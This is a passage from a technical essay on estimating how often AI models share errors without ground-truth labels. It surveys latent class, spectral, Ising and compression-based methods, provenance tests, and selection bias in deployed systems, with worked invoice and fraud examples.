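As Hanada and Futami showed, two sources alone leave too many unknowns. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this for medical tests by using two groups of patients. Their method assumes that the disease is more common in one group, that each test has the same error rates in both groups, and that the two tests err independently given the patient's true condition.

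The same idea applies to invoices. Suppose a company groups its invoices by whether the supplier is established or new. Two models each flag 18% of the established suppliers' invoices as bad, and both flag the same 9%. They each flag 42% of the new suppliers' invoices, and both flag the same 33%. Each group gives three numbers, so there are six numbers for estimating six unknowns: the share of bad invoices in each group and two error rates for each model.

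Each model's flag rate rises by 24 percentage points between the groups. This rise equals δ times the difference in the share of bad invoices, where δ is how much more likely the model is to flag a bad invoice than a good one. Within a group with a share μ of bad invoices, the covariance between the models' flags is δ₁δ₂μ(1 − μ). If both models flag bad invoices more often than good ones, the only solution is that 10% of the established suppliers' invoices and 40% of the new suppliers' are bad, and that each model catches 90% of the bad invoices and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

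Hanada and Futami apply this to annotators by using a prediction model's scores to split items into high and low groups. The groups must contain different shares of positive items, and annotators must be equally prone to error in both.

That last condition is easy to violate. Suppose new suppliers use unfamiliar layouts, so the models wrongly flag 20% of their good invoices instead of 10%, and everything else stays the same. The method then estimates that 57% of the new suppliers' invoices are bad, when the true share is 40%, and that the models catch 78% of bad invoices, when they actually catch 90%. The solution still fits all six numbers exactly. As before, the method also fails when the models share a belief. If both react to whether an invoice looks irregular, the method estimates the share of irregular-looking invoices in each group instead of the share of bad ones.

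### Spectral methods, views and instruments

Spectral methods use the covariances between all pairs of sources in a large pool. If the sources answer independently given the right answer, each covariance is proportional to δᵢδⱼ, so one number per source, δᵢ, explains the whole covariance table except its diagonal. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2014) recovers these numbers from the table's leading eigenvector, the direction along which the sources vary together most. The numbers rank the sources by their average accuracy on the two labels. This method requires less computation than Dawid and Skene's and doesn't depend on a starting guess, but it makes the same independence assumption.

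*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) estimates a single model's error on new data. Instead of requiring three models to be independent, it requires three parts of the input, called views, to be independent among inputs with the same right answer. For an invoice, the views might be its wording, its layout and the supplier's payment history. The assumption is then about the inputs, which an observer may understand better than a model's training, but it can still fail. For example, a fraudster who copies a genuine invoice's wording will probably copy its layout too.

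Earth scientists developed a version for measurements. In 1998 Stoffelen introduced triple collocation to estimate errors in wind measurements from buoys, a satellite and a weather model. Suppose each instrument reports the true wind speed plus its own error, the errors are unrelated to one another, and we have removed any constant difference between the instruments. The variance of the first instrument's error is then the average of

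(x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₃),

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three readings. The true speed cancels in each difference, and the products of different instruments' errors average to zero.

Any error that all three instruments share also cancels. If each instrument's own error has a variance of 1 and the shared error has a variance of 4, the method estimates each instrument's error variance as 1, when it is actually 5. The instruments' errors have a correlation of 0.8.

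### What a fourth source can expose

Four sources form four trios, and each trio gives separate estimates. If some sources share errors and others don't, these estimates may conflict, and a conflict shows that at least one trio isn't independent. An observer can check for conflicts without knowing any right answers.

But some mixed pools pass it. In the table below, "followers" hold the common belief from the earlier example, while "outsiders" err independently on 10% of items.

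| Pool of four | True error rates | Estimates from the trios |
|---|---|---|
| Four followers | 26% each | 10% each, in every trio |
| Three followers, one outsider | Followers 26%, outsider 10% | Followers 10%, outsider 26%, in every trio |
| Two followers, two outsiders | Followers 26%, outsiders 10% | For every source, 10% in two trios and 26% in the third |

The middle row is the most troubling because the estimates from all the trios agree, yet they rank the best source last. The outsider disagrees with the belief on 26% of items, so the method estimates its error rate at 26%. A test of fit on all 16 vote patterns would not reveal the problem either, because the four sources are independent given the belief.

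Only the last pool fails the check, and even there the outputs don't show which pair shares errors. The two members of each pair agree with each other on 82% of items and with either member of the other pair on 69.2%. The votes would be the same if the right answer and the belief swapped roles.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues conjectured that if all four trios give the same estimates, the sources' errors must be uncorrelated within each label. The pool of four followers is a counterexample. On 100,000 items, all its expected counts are whole numbers, so the trios can agree exactly even though phi is 0.53.

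They also prove, for numerical estimates, that equal error covariances between all pairs pass the four-source check. Covariances are equal when every instrument reports the truth plus one shared error and its own noise. This doesn't seem unlikely for models that learned from similar data, though they call it "an unlikely balance point". Four instruments also pass when only three have a shared error, and the method then adds that error to its estimate of the fourth instrument's error.

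They tested the check on three standard datasets. They trained four classifiers of different types on mostly separate features and overlapping samples of the training data. They tried to make the errors as independent as possible, and chose to show the runs that came closest. In the first dataset, where correlations were near zero, the trios' estimates agreed to within about 1%. In a spam dataset, the estimates agreed well for one label, where the average covariance between errors was 0.006, and poorly for the other, where it was 0.067.

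This suggests that conflict between trios may track the strength of dependence when the dependence is uneven. It does not always do so, since the pool of four followers has a covariance of 0.102 by the same measure but no conflict.

Three sources can occasionally expose dependence too, because the formula for π may give an impossible result. On one dataset of personal records, Corrada-Emmanuel found that the errors of two classifiers were correlated enough to put a negative number under the square root. The papers also treat an irrational root as a warning, since the share of "yes" items in a finite test must be a ratio of whole numbers. An irrational root proves that the errors in the sample aren't exactly independent, but small chance correlations are enough to produce one. In a test on artificial data, the root was irrational even though all the estimated accuracies were within five percentage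 points of the truth. For the followers of a common belief, the formula returns exactly one half, so it doesn't reveal their dependence.

### Finding groups of dependent sources

With more sources, an observer can sometimes work out which ones form groups. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2016) extends the spectral approach to pools made up of such groups. Each group follows its own hidden variable, much like the common belief, and the groups are independent given the right answer. The observer can identify the groups because pairs from the same group have a higher covariance than one would predict from a single number for each source.

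Two groups aren't enough to identify the truth. Suppose three sources follow the common belief and two follow the truth, and each source departs from what it follows 10% of the time. The votes clearly reveal the two groups but not which one follows the truth, and a majority vote would favour the wrong one. With three or more groups, assuming that the groups err independently makes it possible to identify the truth as the variable that connects them all. If the groups share a wider belief, the method will find that belief instead.

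Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, argue that language models fit poorly into separate groups. One model may share training data with a second, an architecture with a third and a prompt with a fourth, so their dependencies overlap.

### Models that allow for shared difficulty

Medical statisticians have long known that tests may fail on the same patients. Qu, Tan and Kutner (1996) therefore added a random effect to models like Dawid and Skene's. The random effect is an unobserved trait of each patient, such as how advanced an infection is, that makes every test more or less likely to be positive. The model assumes that this trait is normally distributed and that the tests are independent only given both the disease and the trait. Other models assume that some patients are so clear-cut that every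 test gets them right, while the tests err independently on the rest.

*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models for Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) reports that, with few tests, latent class models with different dependence structures could fit the results almost equally well but imply different accuracies. Comparing fit could therefore fail to identify the right structure, and choosing the wrong one biased the estimates.

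With three yes-or-no sources, the fit can be exactly equal. All the structures in this table produce the same eight vote frequencies as the opening example:

| Dependence structure | Error rate | Phi | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items equally hard, independent errors | 10.0% | 0 | 99.9% |
| Half the items easy for everyone, independent errors on the rest | 11.8% | 0.13 | 99.1% |
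| Common belief that is wrong on 20% of items | 26.0% | 0.53 | 79.9% |

With more sources, observers can tell some of these structures apart. Five sources would be unanimous on 59.0% of items if all items were equally hard and on 63.1% if half were easy, a detectable difference. Observers can learn something about how difficulty varies from this, provided they know that the hidden label is the truth. However many sources they have, they can't distinguish the common belief from independent errors.

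### Ising models

Balasubramanian and colleagues model the dependence between judges directly with Ising models. For each possible right answer, the model has a number for each judge's tendency to vote "yes" and a coupling for each pair of judges. With a coupling of 0.4, a "yes" from one judge multiplies the other's odds of voting "yes" by about 1.5, if the remaining votes stay the same. If the coupling is zero, the two judges' votes are independent given the right answer and the remaining votes.

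If the couplings are the same whichever answer is right, the best rule for combining votes is still a weighted vote. If they differ, the pattern of agreement can itself be evidence. In one of the paper's theoretical examples, each judge votes "yes" half the time whatever the right answer is, so no single vote is informative. But the judges nearly all vote the same way, whether for "yes" or "no", when "yes" is right, and their votes are scattered when "no" is right. A near-unanimous vote for "no" would therefore indicate that the right answer is "yes".

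An observer of such a pool could discover that there are two kinds of item, but would need outside information to know that strong agreement means "yes". The general model has the same ambiguity, because swapping its two hidden classes leaves the fit unchanged.

The fitting procedure resembles Dawid and Skene's, but it also estimates couplings. On three tests with known answers, it labelled items more accurately than a weighted vote that assumed independence. Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge they haven't yet proved that the procedure finds the correct rule.

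The couplings themselves are estimates of dependence made without an answer key. In a poster by Balasubramanian and colleagues, when judges assessed whether comments were toxic, the average coupling was 0.44 between Anthropic models, 0.49 between Meta models and 0.57 between DeepSeek models, compared with 0.30 between models from different companies. The poster describes couplings within a company as consistently higher, but when the judges assessed summaries, the DeepSeek models had an average coupling of 0.10, slightly below the 0.11 between companies.

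I'd treat these numbers as a description of how the votes cluster, and only tentatively as measures of shared error. They measure the dependence left after the model has fitted its own hidden label. If that label is a common belief, the couplings don't include the error the belief causes. For the pool of followers, for example, a model with every coupling set to zero reproduces the votes perfectly.

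### CARE

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models AI judges' scores as depending on several hidden factors. One is the true quality of the answer being judged. The others are confounders, such as a preference for long answers, which shift many judges' scores without making them more accurate.

For numerical scores, CARE starts from the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, which shows which judges' scores remain related after accounting for all the other judges. CARE splits this matrix into S − L. S has few nonzero entries and represents direct links between particular judges, while L represents the influence of a few hidden factors on the whole panel. If the factors are independent and affect the judges in sufficiently different patterns, the eigenvectors of L separate the factors and show how strongly each judge responds to each one.

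For yes-or-no judgments, CARE uses S to sort the judges into three groups that are roughly independent given the hidden factors. It then solves for the hidden states from how often particular votes in all three groups occur together, much as the eight-count method does. With one quality factor and one confounder, the four states are good or bad, each with or without the confounder.

Separating the factors doesn't show which one is quality. By default, CARE chooses the strongest, because quality should cause more shared variation than any confounder. The paper describes this as an objective choice that works well when the strongest shared variation reflects quality. But if length accounts for twice as much of the variation in every judge's scores as quality does, CARE will mistake length for quality. For cases where the default may fail, Zhao and colleagues suggest either choosing the factor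 that influences the judges most evenly or checking the factors against a small set of human-rated answers.

### Which hidden factor is the truth?

Every method needs some such rule, because relabelling the hidden quantities leaves the outputs unchanged.

| Method | Rule for identifying the truth |
|---|---|
| Three-source calculation | The sources are better than chance |
| Eight vote counts, in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* | Of the two solutions, the one with the higher total accuracy is right |
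| Dawid and Skene, starting from the majority vote | The majority is usually right |
| Two groups of items, in Hanada and Futami's version | A designated source says "yes" more often when "yes" is right |
| Spectral ranking | Most sources are better than chance |
| Spectral method for groups | The groups err independently given the truth |
| CARE | The strongest or most evenly spread factor is quality, or human ratings identify it |

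A pool of models that follows a common belief can satisfy all these rules except the one that uses human ratings. In the opening example, the belief is right on 80% of items and every model is right on 74%. The models are better than chance, their majority is usually right, and the belief is both the strongest shared factor and the most evenly spread. Human ratings add information about the truth. On 50 items that people had rated correctly, each model would make about 13 mistakes instead of the 5 the calculation predicts.

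## Can other signs of similarity stand in for right answers?

An observer without an answer key can still learn a lot about how alike two models are by asking them questions that have no answer, comparing how they write, or looking for evidence that one descends from the other. To estimate how often both get the same invoice wrong, she also needs to know how these similarities relate to shared errors, and she can learn that only from a study with right answers.

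### Questions with no right answer

In the random-string test described earlier, models had to pick one of four letters when none was right, and the correlation between some pairs still reached 0.35. This suggests that models don't share errors only because they learned the same false facts. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that largely the same pairs matched most often whether the models always gave their most likely answer or chose with some randomness.

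A simpler explanation is that models tend to choose certain letters. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) reports that most of the models it tested chose B or C more often than those letters were correct. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) attributes a bias toward "A" to the many English sentences that begin with that word. When the researchers relabelled option B as "I", which begins even more sentences, small models switched to "I".

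Such preferences can produce a lot of agreement. Two models that each choose B 70% of the time and every other letter 10% of the time will match on 52% of strings, even if the strings have no effect on their choices. But the chart of the random-string results uses Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected from each model's letter frequencies. For these two models, kappa is (0.52 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0. A fixed preference therefore can't explain a kappa of 0.35, and something in the strings must have led both models to favor the same letter.

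Two models may match more often than their letter frequencies predict for a trivial reason: both tend to pick a letter they have just seen. If the strings use the 94 printable keyboard characters, about three-quarters of them contain at least one capital A, B, C or D. Leaving those four letters out of the strings would test this explanation.

Shuffling the options would also help, but only with preferences for a position. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models saw the answer options for 400 legal questions without the questions. The right option appeared in each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignores the wording is right in each position exactly as often as it picks that position, so its four accuracies add up to 1. One model's accuracies added up to 1.427, so it was also responding to the wording of the right options.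 If two models respond to wording in the same way, they will still match after the options are shuffled.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the correlation comes from shared inductive biases (tendencies a model gets from its design and training), not from shared knowledge. I think the test supports a weaker claim, that models can match without shared knowledge. We can't tell from the strings how much of the matching on real questions has the same cause.

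Suppose two models have to guess on 50 of 1,000 invoices, each with four possible accounts, and their guesses have a kappa of 0.35. If they guess each account equally often, they will choose the same account on about 51% of those invoices instead of 25%, and the same wrong account on about 19 of them instead of 9. Their shared guessing habit would therefore add about ten identical errors, or about a hundred if they had to guess on 500 invoices. Testing them on the strings doesn't measure how often they guess on invoices.

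Models' preferences for certain answer letters are also a poor guide to whether they share an origin. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found no consistent preference even among Llama models of different sizes trained on the same data.

### Open-ended writing

Longer responses give an observer more to compare. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 real user requests with no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They then compared the responses using embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. The usual score for comparing two lists, cosine similarity, is 1 when the lists, as vectors, point in the same direction.

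The average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models also used the same phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may offer less variety than it seems to, but they don't establish the cause.

Whether 0.71 to 0.82 is high depends on what unrelated writers would score. Responses to different requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they have no topic in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard by using pairs of responses from the original study that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending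 on how the ideas were sorted. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request.

Some convergence remains. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with two to three times that share of the original study's same-request pairs. In the original study, the 50 most similar responses to each request came from about eight models on average. They would all come from one model if each model wrote in an entirely distinct way, and from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote a response.

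In a new sample of 750 responses from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% compared time to a river. Nobody knows how often people would do the same, and the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. The researchers tried to collect human responses for comparison but abandoned the pilot because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

The same models can also look more or less alike depending on how an observer words the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the variety in their pooled responses rose from 13.8 to 44.8.

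More importantly, a metaphor has no right answer, so if two models both write about rivers, they share a habit, but we can't infer that they also misread the same invoices.

### Compressing pairs of responses

Tieman and Markou (2026) tested that question directly in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They gave 38 models the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 190,000 responses, and checked whether models that write alike also give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

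Among pairs of models with comparable accuracy, similarity of meaning had no detectable association with shared wrong answers, so Tieman and Markou used a measure based on file compression instead.

A compressor shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately. Let C(x) be the compressed length of response x and C(xy) the compressed length of x followed by y. The compression distance is

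[C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

Suppose x compresses to 400 bytes and y to 500. If they have no patterns in common, they compress to 900 bytes together, and the distance is (900 − 400)/500 = 1. If they compress to 600 bytes together, the distance is 0.4. The distance between two identical texts is close to 0, because the second copy adds almost nothing to the compressed size.

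Two responses can also compress in similar ways just because they use similar characters, such as many digits or asterisks. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response 20 times. A shuffled response keeps its length and characters but loses the order that makes words and phrases. For each request, they used the distances between shuffled responses to predict the distances between the real ones across all 703 pairs of models. They then averaged the difference between the real and predicted distances over the requests.

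This permutation control can separate pairs that have nearly the same raw distance. The raw distance was 0.675 between a Granite model and a Hermes model, and 0.678 between GPT-5.6 and a Grok model. After the correction, the first pair scored −0.047, which means the two models were closer than their characters predict. The second pair scored +0.013, which means they were slightly farther apart than predicted.

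Each model answered every benchmark question five times. Tieman and Markou took all pairings of two models' answers in which at least one was wrong, and counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer. They corrected for chance using how often the other 36 models agreed on a wrong answer to the same question.

To relate the two measures, they ranked the pairs by corrected distance and by shared error. They then removed from both rankings whatever they could predict from similarity of meaning, the pair's average accuracy and the gap between the two accuracies. The partial rank association is the correlation between what remained. It would be −1 if greater distance always went with fewer shared errors, and 0 if there were no relation.

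The association averaged −0.216 across the ten benchmarks, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. It was negative on every benchmark but distinguishable from zero on only four. It was strongest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, at −0.452. Because the same 38 models were tested on all ten benchmarks, the results aren't independent confirmations.

The sign of the result also depends on the permutation control. With accuracy held fixed, the raw distance had an association of +0.101 with shared errors, so pairs that were farther apart shared slightly more errors. Applying the control changed the association to −0.148, and allowing for similarity of meaning as well brought it to −0.216. Tieman and Markou argue that the control isolates the part of the distance that reflects how a model produces text. That may be right, but the result needs repeating on a new set of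 models because its sign depends on this control.

### What the distance says about one pair

An association of −0.216 is very weak for a buyer considering two particular models. It accounts for less than 5% of the variation in ranks left after the controls. Suppose the buyer compares two pairs of models that match on accuracy and similarity of meaning. If the data are roughly normal, the pair with the greater distance will share fewer errors about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even on Humanity's Last Exam, the figure would be only about 66%.

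The buyer would also have trouble computing the corrected distance, which is relative to the other models in the study and so can't be calculated for two models alone. The accuracy controls require answer keys, and little of the association remains without those controls. When Tieman and Markou controlled only for the gap between two models' accuracies, and not for their average accuracy, the association was −0.037. The buyer could use accuracies from public tests, but these may not hold for her documents.

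Even the most distant fifth of pairs shared more errors than chance predicts, so a large distance doesn't imply independence. Their chance-corrected rate of shared error was 0.086, compared with 0.167 among the closest pairs. The distance might help narrow down a long list of candidate models, though Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether panels chosen this way make fewer mistakes.

### Common ancestry

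A more direct approach is to ask where the models came from. Company names and published architectures are easy to look up, but they predict only modest differences in shared error. Ghanem explains that switching vendors is a weak guarantee of different errors. The training procedure changes, and perhaps the base model, but the new model has typically learned from much of the same public text. The buyer may also connect it to the same search tools and give it the same prompts.

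Several tests use a model's behaviour to judge whether it descends from another model. The one in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) requires only sending prompts and reading the outputs. Adapting a model for a new task usually changes it only a little, so a descendant's outputs should match its parent's more often than they match an unrelated model's. Suppose a suspect model gives the same output as its possible parent on 300 of 1,000 prompts. That is strong evidence of descent if the closest unrelated model matches the suspect on 200 prompts, but hardly any evidence if it matches on 290.

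Other tests need inside information about one of the models. *Stemma* (2026) uses the scores the possible parent gives each candidate for the next word, and assumes that the suspect's provider isn't altering responses to evade the test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order in which the parent saw its training examples, since later examples leave a stronger trace. Developers shuffle the examples, so an unrelated model's text should match that order only by chance. Developers can use these tests to check whether someone has reused their model, but a customer comparing two closed models usually can't use them.

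A positive result shows descent, but not how many of the parent's errors the descendant still makes. Further training on invoices may have corrected many of them or added new ones. A negative result is even less informative about shared error. The first test checks whether two models are more alike than unrelated models are, so it treats whatever all models have in common as background. That includes mistakes every model learned from the same web pages, which can be the most damaging ones for a panel.

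Kim and colleagues found that the Google and Writer models mentioned at the start, text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100. They gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of these, differing on only about four. Two Llama models with a known relationship gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. At that rate, they would have differed on more than 90 out of 3,100.

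This can't be a coincidence, but the answers alone aren't enough to tell which of several explanations is right. One model may derive from the other, both may derive from a third, one service may have passed its questions to the other, or someone may have recorded one model's answers under both names.

For near-duplicates like these, agreement does almost determine the error correlation. The two models agreed on an even larger share of all the questions, so they disagreed on less than 0.13% of them. By the earlier formula, phi must then be at least about 0.93, as long as each model errs on between 1% and 99% of questions. An observer without an answer key could therefore tell that the second model adds practically nothing, but not whether the two models fail together on 1% of questions or 22%.

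### Rare mistakes as evidence of copying

The HELM pair stands out because the two models matched on mistakes. Researchers who combine databases have long used the same kind of evidence. A rare false value shared by two sources is a strong clue that one copied the other. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives examples of false reports that spread from one source to another, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) covers how to find the true value when sources conflict and some may depend on others.

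We can see why by comparing how likely each outcome is with and without copying. Suppose two sources each report the wrong bank account number for 10% of suppliers, and each supplier has 20 equally likely wrong numbers. Either the sources are independent, or one copies the other half the time.

| Outcome for one supplier | If independent | If one copies half the time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81.0% | 85.5% | 1.06 |
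| Same wrong number | 0.05% | 5.03% | 100 |
| Different numbers | 18.95% | 9.48% | 0.5 |

The last column gives the factor by which each outcome multiplies the odds of copying. A shared right answer barely changes the odds, because accurate sources agree anyway. One identical mistake multiplies them by about 100, as much as 85 shared right answers combined. If a hundred suppliers produce 85 shared right answers, 5 identical mistakes and 10 conflicts, the combined factor is about a billion.

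The argument depends on the mistake being rare. Suppose sources choose the same wrong number in 80% of their errors, perhaps because it appears on an old letterhead. An identical mistake then multiplies the odds by only about 8. If the supplier's records are also so confusing that each source is wrong 90% of the time, the factor drops to about 1.4. Language models often choose the same tempting wrong option, so a few matching errors on multiple-choice questions are weak evidence.

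Without an answer key, an observer can see that an answer is rare in a large pool but can't tell whether it is wrong. If only two of ten models return a particular account number, they may have inherited the same mistake, or they may be the only two that looked up the supplier's current details. Even overwhelming evidence of copying, such as the billion-to-one record, comes from items that someone checked. A copier also repeats its source's right answers, so how often both are wrong on other items depends on how accurate the source is on those items.

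### From a common origin to a number

Suppose a future measure of similarity could place phi between 0.3 and 0.7 for a particular pair of models on a particular task. None of the signs above comes close to that precision, except for near-duplicates. Suppose also that the two models disagree on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no items, that each is wrong on 50 of those, and that both do better than chance overall. By the earlier formula, each model's error rate is then between 7.7% and 21.1%, so both are wrong on between 27 and 161 items.

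The company would still not know whether 3% or 18% of the answers its models agree on are wrong. If it checked 100 of those answers, chosen at random, against the right answers, it would expect to find about 3 mistakes in the first case and about 18 in the second.

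## Why is shared error hard to observe in live use?

To measure how often two systems fail together, an operator needs both systems' answers to the same items, along with the right answers. Live use seldom produces such a record. Usually only one system handles an item, and often nobody finds out whether it was right. When people do check answers, they tend to check the ones a system flagged, and an estimate of the correlation between the systems' errors based on those answers can even have the wrong sign.

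### Most items go to only one system

Running two models on every item costs about twice as much as running one, so operators have a good reason not to. Suppose an online marketplace uses two models to decide whether product listings break its rules, and sends each listing to one of them at random. Even if staff later establish the truth about every listing, the marketplace learns only each model's error rate, say 10%. If both models had judged every listing, they might both have been wrong on anywhere from 0% to 10% of listings, so phi, the correlation between their errors, could be anywhere from −0.11 to 1.

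Sorting each model's separate records by type of listing can show which types are hard for both models, but not whether the models fail on the same listings within a type. Suppose each model errs on 2.5% of ordinary listings and on 40% of the most difficult fifth. If their errors were independent within each type, both would be wrong on 3.25% of all listings, and phi would be 0.25. But the two models in the earlier invoice-sorting example had these same error rates, and both were wrong on 6% of the invoices, with a phi of 0.56.

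Some operators ask a second model when the first seems unsure, but this creates pairs of answers mostly for hard items. On the hard invoices, the same two models had a phi of 0.42 and were both wrong 26% of the time, but neither figure holds for all the invoices together.

### The right answer comes late or never

A cardholder may dispute a payment weeks after a bank's model approved it, and the bank may have replaced the model by then. An employer that turns down an applicant never learns how well she would have done the job.

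Users also leave many mistakes unreported. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations between people and AI systems. They found that 79% of failures were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. When they replaced the original responses, from around 2024, with responses from three newer models, failures became much rarer, but the vast majority were still invisible.

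An operator that relies on complaints to find errors will find an even smaller fraction of the shared ones. Suppose two companies use different models to answer the same 1,000 customer questions. Each model is wrong on 100 and both are wrong on 60, so phi is 0.56. If each wrong answer has a 21% chance of being discovered, independently of the others, the companies will discover about 21 of each model's errors, but they will discover both errors on only two or three of the 60 questions that both models got wrong. Treating the discovered errors as the only errors would give a phi of about 0.11.

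Sometimes a decision determines whether anyone learns if the prediction behind it was right. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, give the example of bail. The court finds out whether a defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him. Judges choose whom to release, so the defendants with known outcomes aren't a random sample. If two risk models both wrongly rate a man as dangerous and the judge follows their advice, he stays in jail and the court never discovers their shared mistake.

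D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general problem that the data for evaluating a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve on. The usual corrections for a biased sample typically give extra weight to the checked items that most resemble the unchecked ones, but this may not help. If judges detain every defendant of a certain kind, for example, there are no released defendants of that kind to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything relevant that the decision-makers knew. In practice, the records may omit some of this information, such as a defendant's manner in court, which can also influence a judge.

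### Checking selected items changes the estimate

Selection reduces the amount of data and can also distort the result. Suppose two fraud detectors examine the same payments, 1,000 of which are fraudulent. Each detector misses 200 of these, including 120 that both miss, so phi for the fraudulent payments is 0.5. The bank investigates a payment only if at least one detector flags it. It therefore finds 880 fraudulent payments: 720 that both flagged, 80 that only the first flagged and 80 that only the second flagged.

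None of the 120 shared misses can appear among these 880, so each detector seems to have missed 80, or 9.1%, and the two never seem to have missed the same one. The apparent phi is −0.1. The bank would conclude that each detector catches what the other misses, although 60% of each detector's misses are shared.

The bank would have found the same 880 payments whether there had been 0, 9 or 400 shared misses. The true phi would have been −0.1, 0 or 0.73 respectively, but the apparent phi would have been −0.1 in every case. Investigating ten times as many flagged payments would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce its bias.

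Other ways of choosing payments produce other values for the same two detectors:

| Fraudulent payments in the record | Number | Apparent phi |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Those that at least one detector flagged | 880 | −0.1 |
| Those on which the detectors agreed | 840 | 1 |
| Those on which the detectors disagreed | 160 | −1 |
| Those that the first detector flagged | 800 | Undefined |

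When two models agree on a yes-or-no item, they are either both right or both wrong. A content moderation team that tests any two models only on posts where they agreed will find a phi of 1, as long as the models were right on some posts and wrong on others. If the team sends only disputed posts to an expert, exactly one model is wrong on each post, and phi is −1 as long as each model is wrong on some of them. In the last row, the first detector has no misses, so phi is undefined.

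Lawyers who use AI to search for documents face the same problem, because they read only what the software passes to them. So do the human experts in Chang and Zhang's example, who read only the 200 papers that the three AI reviewers nominated. Of the 120 papers the experts accepted, 90 were nominated by only one reviewer (30 for each reviewer), 18 by exactly two (6 for each pair), and 12 by all three.

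Among the 120 accepted papers, the first two reviewers each missed 66 and both missed 30, which gives a phi of −0.21. If the experts would also have accepted 180 of the 800 papers that nobody nominated, then both reviewers missed all 180 of those too. The true phi would be 0.19, so the reviewers' mistakes would be positively correlated overall, even though they are negatively correlated among the accepted papers.

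### Providers hide and change their models

Even a complete record of answers may not identify which models produced them. Two companies may build their products on the same base model without disclosing it. Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet an engineering standard for independent checking, which requires technical, managerial and financial independence, and still license the same model.

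Regulators have trouble with the same question. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, surveyed its member authorities in early 2025. According to its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), some firms that buy a model and then modify it report it as a third-party model, while others report it as their own. Ten banks could therefore each report an internally developed model even though all ten models came from one supplier.

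One product name can also cover several models. Some services route each request to a cheaper or a more capable model, depending on how difficult the request seems. Suppose a company compares such a service with model B. The service sends half of the company's requests to a copy of B and the other half to a model whose errors are independent of B's, and all the models are wrong 10% of the time. The company would measure a phi of 0.5, although phi is 1 for half the requests and 0 for the rest. If the provider later sent every request to the copy of B, phi would rise to 1 with no change in the service's name or error rate.

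Updates cause a similar problem. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members at the June 2026 meeting noted that third-party providers offer limited transparency and that the models within a larger system can be updated independently of one another. The members come from banks, technology companies and research institutes, and speak for themselves, not for the Bank. Even without a new model, an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to an October 2026 Financial Stability Board report quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

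A company that checks 20 invoices a day needs 50 days to check 1,000. If a provider replaces its model halfway through, half of the sample comes from a model no longer in use.

A rise in accuracy doesn't mean that shared errors have become rarer. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared yearly tests of commercial AI services from 2020 to 2022. Amazon's service for judging whether a text is positive or negative made 303 fewer errors in 2021 than in 2020 on a set of about 12,000 texts. It corrected 78 errors on texts that Baidu's and Google's services also got wrong, but made 78 new errors on other texts that both of those services got wrong. The number of texts that all three got wrong didn't fall, so these texts made up a larger share of the Amazon service's remaining errors.

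This was an extreme case of a general pattern. On average, items that both competitors got wrong made up 27% of the errors a service could have corrected, but only 10% of its improvement. A company that combined these services would therefore have gained less from the updates than expected from the services' accuracy scores.

### Each company has its own records

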